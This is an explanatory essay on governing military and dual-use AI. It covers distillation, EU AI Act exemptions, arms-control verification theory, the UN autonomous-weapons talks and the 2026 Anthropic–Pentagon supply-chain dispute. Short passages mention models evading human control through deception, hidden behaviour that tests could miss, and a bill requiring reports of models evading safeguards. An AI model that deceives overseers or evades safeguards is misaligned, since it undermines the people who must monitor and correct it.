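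Even if a company keeps its model's weights private, other developers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They need only an account that lets them ask the teacher questions. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason for the narrowing gap and cites a 2023 Stanford project in which researchers spent $600 to produce a model similar in some respects to one that had cost $82,000 to train. The comparison understates the cost of distillation because the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained, and the $600 excludes that original training. The team spent the money teaching the model to follow instructions with 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

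Distillation can therefore save a developer many experiments and much of the work of preparing data, but somebody still has to train the student's underlying model. Developers can use a free open-weight model as that starting point, so distillation and open weights together weaken chip controls more than either does alone. Distillation is also better for catching up with the teacher model than for overtaking it, because the student tends to learn what is in the teacher's outputs.

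AI companies can look for suspicious accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Copiers are hard to detect because their questions can look like those of ordinary customers. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers in AI companies and arrange exclusive early access to models with breakthrough abilities. Early access would give American forces a head start, but copying could begin as soon as a model was released to the public, and the company would earn nothing from the model's other customers until then.

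## Can civilian and military AI be governed by separate rules?

Export controls limit who can obtain chips and models. Most other AI laws limit what people do with them, and those laws usually exempt the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest example. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor.

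artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* contains the drafters' reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence is subject to public international law, which the drafters thought a better framework for the use of force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024 with a similar gap. National defence is outside that treaty altogether. Governments also need not apply it to work that protects national security, though such work must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

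The limits of these exclusions are unclear. EU law distinguishes national security, which is the responsibility of member states, from public security, which includes ordinary policing. A police force that searches a crowd with face-recognition software has to follow the AI Act, while an intelligence agency that runs the same software on the same crowd may not have to. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, national and public security are hard to separate, which could limit the exception's effect and leave people unsure which rules apply. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the exclusions narrowly, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports.

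In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined a "dual-use foundation model". Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The order counted one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

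President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "dual-use" in the wide sense, which concerns helpful and harmful uses. A model could therefore qualify without any military use, and military use alone was not enough. Until officials wrote a more technical definition, companies had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety tests and the steps they took to protect the model's weights. Biden addressed military and intelligence uses in a separate memorandum, which he signed a year later. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

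### One model, two customers

A company that trains a general model and sells it to European hospitals to read scans and summarise patients' records must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that the model could cause serious harm on a large scale, and the company must also assess and reduce that risk. A diagnostic tool that uses the model would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, which will bring further duties once the high-risk rules apply.

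An army then buys the same model, assuming the company's terms allow it. A contractor connects the model to drone video to list vehicles for officers to attack. The Act does not cover this targeting system, even if the contractor has not changed the model. Under the same recital, the Act applies to a military system when somebody uses it for a civilian purpose. The company keeps its duties for the model throughout because it still sells to hospitals.

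The Act can therefore separate civilian from military uses without deciding whether the model itself is civilian or military. This is workable as law because each customer can usually tell which rules apply, but it is a weaker check on safety. Tests for hospitals would show how often the model misreads a scan, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the model mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry. The army is responsible for checking that. States that joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons are lawful, but lawyers can dispute whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon.

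Adapting a civilian AI model for military use can take little work. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a diagnostic model that developers adapt for battlefield triage or combat decisions. Adapting a narrow program that recognises tumours would take far more work.

### What inspectors must see, and what they might learn

A government can enforce separate rules at home because it can inspect its own companies and question its own officers. Rival governments can do this to each other only if they agree to it. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of when rivals will agree. They argued that under every arms agreement, inspectors have to learn enough to catch cheating, but a government will refuse to admit them if they would learn too much about everything else.

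Distinguishability, one of two properties of a technology that affect this trade-off, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how differently the two versions are developed, where armed forces keep theirs, and how quickly one version could be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need a closer look than satellite photographs provide.

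Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the idea from economists' work on general-purpose technologies. When integration is high, inspections reveal more sensitive information. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might also learn how to defeat the army's unarmed drones and how a valuable battery is designed. Nuclear technology is less integrated, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks.

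Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they intended as a complete list of the weapons and weapon platforms modern states have used to arm themselves. Some of these changed character over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2: long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles |
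| No | Narrowly | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on some, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Widely | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Agreements on many, with no inspections or closely limited ones |
| No | Widely | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost none |

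They call the last combination the "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspection.

Warships show how states can limit a technology that is widespread but easy to recognise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections. Heavy guns and armour made a battleship hard to pass off as a merchant vessel, so each navy could monitor the others through its own intelligence and keep foreigners out of its shipyards.

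The best evidence for the theory comes from technologies that moved between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the armed forces were putting their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

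By the late 1970s, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian vehicle, and the Americans thought inspections would reveal too much about their own satellites.

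The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments had signed a second agreement on missiles in June of that year, so worsening relations between the superpowers do not easily explain the stall. This comparison between the two negotiations is more persuasive than the totals in the table, because two of the table's four groups are very small and the same scholars judged both the technologies and the outcomes.

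### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their software, so a foreign inspector would need access to the inner workings of both. Armies and companies are putting AI into so many products that neither would allow this. Vaynman and Volpe think the problem would remain even if rivals trusted each other more and understood the technology better. They suggest that states instead agree on rules for behaviour and watch for its effects, although a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

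This is a forecast, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only improves other weapons, such as electricity or microprocessors. Most of those would have fallen in the dead zone, and no international agreement limits them. But they acknowledged that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of a treaty on electricity is weak evidence of whether one was possible. Some governments do see a benefit in limiting military AI, so it is a harder case than electricity and a better test.

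Hickey accepts the theory but argues that the difficulty of telling a model's civilian uses from its military ones changes as people develop and use it. The stages are, in order, the inputs (data, algorithms and computing power), the trained model's abilities, the products developers build with it, and the rules under which customers use those products. Civilian and military purposes overlap at every stage. Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to tell them apart, and thinks foundation models might also help analysts detect military activity in large amounts of data. But the same models make false information easier to produce, so the net effect is uncertain.

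### Watching the training run

Large training runs are easier to observe than uses of AI because they need a lot of hardware in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second as a capacity at which regulators might look more closely at a group of chips, and the 2023 executive order required reports at the same level. Reaching that level takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which at full speed would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use on average. A site like that is difficult to hide from satellites or grid operators.

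However, observers would learn the size of a training run but not its purpose. The same training prepares a general model for use in hospitals and in armies, so nobody can tell civilian and military runs apart during training. Developers usually adapt the finished model for military use later by training it on specialised examples, which can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. Monitoring therefore suits a rule that applies to everyone, such as the worldwide pause that Al Ramiah and colleagues want, better than separate rules for civilian and military AI.

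Even a common limit on training compute would need constant revision as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose testing new models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the limit whenever one matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. In the EU, the Commission can already change the thresholds in the AI Act without a new law, but rival states would have to negotiate each revision.

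### Forbidding particular things

A narrow ban applies to a specific weapon or decision, so regulators don't have to sort AI models into civilian and military ones. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Lasers were already common in surgery, shops and gunsights, and the ban did not restrict those uses. It has no inspections, but it has held reasonably well, perhaps because few armies wanted the weapon.

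Some military decisions are also specific enough to have their own rule. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is complying, but neither has an obvious reason to give AI that decision. The commitment is therefore easy to keep, and it may still discourage a general who wants to use AI to decide faster.

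Hickey proposes limits on particular weapon platforms, modelled on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count missiles without knowing anything about the software inside. This approach works for large weapons that only armies own, but works badly for small drones, which anyone can buy and which are in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

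### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who want international control of AI often point to nuclear inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian plants. Inspectors measure the nuclear material, compare it with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. The treaty did not forbid its members to enrich uranium or run reactors.

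Several features of the nuclear control system carry over to AI. Nuclear technology depends on fissile material and AI depends on advanced chips, both of which are scarce and made by few suppliers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a chip registry and checks on buyers' identities, which resemble the records that nuclear plants keep of their material. Governments also agreed on nuclear controls even though civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart.

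In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They accepted nuclear inspections partly to show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. A country with a large AI industry could likewise want inspections to reassure a nervous rival.

Uranium's enrichment level shows what it is for. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent, and inspectors can find traces of highly enriched material by wiping surfaces inside a plant. A model's weights contain no similar marker of their purpose. A thief could also copy them and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. And the compute needed for a given AI ability has fallen far faster than the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

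AI differs from nuclear technology most in how closely it is integrated with the rest of the economy. Governments could admit nuclear inspectors because reactors and enrichment plants stand apart from other industries. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals, rival software companies and a defence ministry at once. Inspectors could count its chips and read its electricity meters without revealing much about those customers, but they could not check for military use that way. They would have to examine the customers' work, which few governments would allow.

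Rules on military AI also have more potential violators than rules on nuclear weapons. Righetti and Boulanin contrast nuclear weapons, which only a few determined states can make, with home-made robotic weapons, which any motivated person can build from free designs and ordinary parts. Ukraine's makers of attack drones, for example, use Betaflight, a free flight-control program. Only the most expensive AI models are similarly limited to a few actors, and only until someone publishes the weights.

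Nuclear controls also have a mixed record. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider powers, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Inspection nevertheless made cheating harder, and most countries that could have built a bomb have not.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments are trying to write narrow rules for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They are working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also bans blinding lasers. Any of its 128 members can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch held 30 days of formal meetings on a draft.

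The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A government could therefore claim that a weapon is not covered if a person identifies the target and the machine does the rest. Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025) covers an earlier meeting where delegates argued over the definition, including the word "identify". The army's targeting system in the hospital example would not count either, as long as an officer approved each attack. It would be outside both the AI Act and the new rules, and only the general laws of war and the army's own regulations would apply.

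Much of the draft concerns behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommended. It would bar armies from using autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot predict and limit. Armies should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning during use. The draft's standard for human involvement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners had long asked for "meaningful human control", and an event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, for the September 2026 session had the "retreat from 'meaningful'" in its title.

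The draft leaves each state to check its own compliance through legal reviews, tests and investigations. Outside inspectors would struggle to tell allowed military uses from forbidden ones, because a drone that needs permission to fire and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different software. Inspectors face a similar difficulty in telling military uses from civilian ones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, since a machine may not recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target only until it goes back to carrying passengers, and a weapon launched earlier might not detect the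 change. Compliance with the second rule would be easier to check than compliance with any standard of human judgement, because investigators can often establish what a weapon hit but rarely what its operator was thinking.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but it did not include everything the Red Cross had asked for. The following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Türkiye had already stated, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgement created no new legal standard.

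On 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference chair described this as a decision to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The members did not settle whether the result will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

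The opponents are among the leading developers of such weapons and want fewer restrictions. Problems of inspection do not explain this result, since the draft contains no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal, and here the opponents' interests were decisive. Their theory will matter more if the drafting succeeds, because it predicts a treaty with little or no outside checking.

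Some observers and former military officials want willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, without the need for consensus. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main producers refused to sign would probably face the same pressure, and a software setting is also harder to recognise than a mine.

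## Who decides how a company's AI is used in war?

Few treaties or laws deal with particular military uses of AI, so what an army may do with a commercial model often depends on its contract with the maker. The question hardly came up when the Air Force bought chips for the Minuteman missile, because the chipmakers had no say in how it used them. Companies that make language models license them on written terms, which usually forbid some uses. They can ask an army to accept those terms, and an army that objects can use another supplier.

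Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace this position to a change in American policy that began in the late 1970s. During the Second World War, officials had allocated raw materials and set prices for the companies that made weapons. Later governments handed more technology development to private firms and lost much of their own ability to build and maintain technology. Toh and Mullins' main example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. Taxpayers paid to develop it, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US armed forces.

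### What the Maven protest changed

In April 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon project that was using Google's image-recognition software on drone video. Google replied that the software only marked images for people to review. The staff objected that the work could also help the Pentagon choose targets, and about a dozen of them resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training.

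The protest changed the project's supplier but did not stop the work, which Palantir soon took over. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In May 2026, Google was one of eight companies that agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

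### What Anthropic refused

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, when their dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

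Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these written limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

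In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for objecting to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent mass surveillance. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary and offered to work on their reliability. Better models would weaken this objection but strengthen the one to surveillance.

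Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, saw the limits as an attempt to control operations. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. If so, an officer might have had to wait for a company's answer in the middle of a mission. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits.

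The Pentagon's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, reports that press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

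### The ultimatum and the label

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

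Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. A government can need a product and distrust the company that makes it, so the threats are not quite contradictory. But a government that wants to compel the supply of a product can hardly believe the product itself is unsafe to use.

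On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The formal paperwork reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the latest draft contract. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

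The label threatened far more of Anthropic's income than the loss of its $200 million Pentagon agreement. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover and argued that the law could not apply to contractors' unrelated business.

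### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
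| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: the judge suspended the measures | 8 April 2026: the court refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, so it does not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

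Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the Washington appeals court, read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good motives, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it would train the new versions the Pentagon would need. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

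The rulings on the two laws can both stand, because the 2018 definition is broader and the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since they concern the same decisions by the same officials. Hegseth's deadline suggests that the contract term mattered, but the term cannot explain why he tried to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the armed forces.

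Whether the Pentagon could detect an unwelcome change in a new version of Claude is also in dispute. The Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes Justice Department lawyers calling AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Tests can miss a hidden behaviour, but that is true of every supplier's models. The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic had a known reason to object to some uses, but a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet about its objections.

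On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that favoured the president in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

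### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI agreed to a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, but claims to have protected three similar limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes technical controls meant to help enforce these limits. The models run only in the cloud, because a model installed on a drone or other device could end up directing a weapon. OpenAI also runs and can update its own safety software, including programs that check for forbidden uses.

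OpenAI therefore kept more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon had objected that Anthropic might change its model's behavior during a war, but it accepted a supplier that openly kept the right to update the checks on its model. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have cared mainly about the wording of the contract.

The wording matters because neither of Anthropic's two concerns is clearly unlawful. Buying Americans' data is often legal. On weapons, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon wrote that rule and can change it. The limits of a contract that permits any lawful use can therefore loosen without the company's agreement. When OpenAI published its terms, The Decoder similarly criticized the phrase for leaving plenty of room for interpretation. OpenAI's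 technical controls partly address this, provided the company keeps running them and is willing to block a customer's lawful request. If it blocked one, the Pentagon could make the same complaint it made about Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon holds that elected governments should set military policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a commander cannot build plans around a vital supplier who reserves control over lawful uses.

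This argument supports choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do and which Anthropic had offered to make easier. It does not explain why the government should punish a supplier that declines. A defender of the Pentagon can reply that changing suppliers is difficult when a model is already part of other companies' products. Claude was the first leading model on the classified networks, and Toh and Mullins cite reports that the armed forces struggled to remove it. The appeals court accepted that a complete break was more practical than examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable case for excluding Claude from defence systems, but not for Hegseth's wider ban, which even the government's lawyers did not defend.

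AI companies can answer that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they think unsafe or wrong. They also know how their models fail. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is similar to an engine manufacturer refusing to certify an engine beyond the speeds it has tested, which would not mean the manufacturer was taking over the air force. His objection to surveillance is moral, and Anthropic has no special expertise on moral questions.

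Critics can point out that a company's refusal rarely prevents anything. Palantir replaced Google, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. If every leading company refused together, a few executives would have decided the matter for the whole country. Supporters can reply that a refusal makes the dispute public. Few people outside the Pentagon would otherwise have noticed the "any lawful use" clause, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. This reply has some force, but public attention did not change the terms the Pentagon offered to other companies.

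A legislature could avoid both problems by writing the limits into law. Contracts are now a partial and poor substitute for regulation. A contract binds only its parties, who can change it in private, and it ends when they stop doing business. Anthropic could not have reliably enforced its own limits, because it could not see whether the Pentagon was breaking them. A law on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier, and to any model the Pentagon built itself.

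The main difficulty is that legislatures act slowly and often defer to presidents on security. Congress passed its main law on domestic intelligence surveillance in 1978, after decades of abuses. But it passes a defence authorisation act every year, and it used one in 1969 to restrict the research the Pentagon could fund, so it has a regular opportunity to legislate on military AI. In 2026 it had not agreed on what the law should be, and some of these limits still existed only in companies' contracts.

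Toh and Mullins think laws would not be enough, because the Pentagon cannot control systems it only rents. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise and own key parts of its AI, starting with the data systems that feed the models. They accept that this would cost more at first and that the armed forces would still buy commercial technology. The proposal is more realistic for data than for models, since the Pentagon has already largely replaced its own language models with commercial ones.

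### What else the state can do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. President Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI companies report their largest training runs.

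Nobody knows whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits, because Hegseth chose the supply chain label instead. The act's regulations allow a supplier to reject an order if it does not normally supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale. The government could have argued that it wanted the same model without two sentences of the contract. Anthropic could have answered that those sentences were among its usual terms. If the model's training had also led it to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon would have needed a newly trained version, which looks more like a different product.

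Courts have limited this kind of compulsion before. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Secrecy orders give the government power over inventions it did not fund. Under a 1951 law, if a defence agency advises that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must keep it secret. The inventor can't disclose the invention but can ask for compensation. About 6,000 such orders are in force, many of them on government-funded work. A 1978 order against the cryptographer George Davida was unpopular. Because the power affects people who apply for patents, an AI company can largely avoid it by keeping its methods as trade secrets. That may be one reason the National Security Agency reportedly asked, rather than ordered, AI companies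 to pause their cryptography research in 2026.

President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in June 2026. A presidential memorandum instructs officials, so it can affect what they buy and on what terms. It cannot by itself make a company sell, and a later president can withdraw it.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that, according to Vincent, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to report who can access their model weights, how they protect their models, and any cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting on its own. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and other serious problems within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules.

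The bill would let the Pentagon check for some of the things it feared from Anthropic, such as a hidden change to a model, without having to decide whether to trust the company. The provisions Vincent describes put duties on suppliers but do not forbid any military use, so the bill would not resolve the original dispute.

### Do governments always take control?

Some people think this argument over contracts is temporary, because governments always end up controlling a technology that changes the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build superhuman AI.

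Nuclear technology is the best example for this view. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and made information about nuclear weapons secret, whoever had discovered it. But in 1954 it began allowing private companies to own reactors under licence.

The US Navy took over private radio stations when the United States entered the First World War in 1917, and afterwards asked Congress to make its control permanent, but Congress refused. The Navy then encouraged General Electric to form the Radio Corporation of America, so that a British company would not dominate long-distance radio. This gave the Navy a friendly private supplier instead of the monopoly it had wanted. Encryption is a clearer example of the American government failing to keep control of a technology. It tried for decades to keep strong ciphers from spreading, then gave up most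 of its controls.

Radio let admirals command fleets across oceans, and code-breaking influenced the outcome of the Second World War. Supporters of the claim could still say that radio and encryption did not change state power enough to count. But if a technology counts only when a government has taken control of it, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing about AI.

The cases better support a weaker claim, that governments usually get to use such a technology themselves even when they can't decide who else uses it. The Pentagon lost one supplier in 2026 and signed agreements with eight others. It could remove Claude from its networks, but Anthropic kept selling Claude to other customers. In April, weeks after the supply chain label, White House officials still met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding weaknesses in software. According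 to news reports in the California court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.
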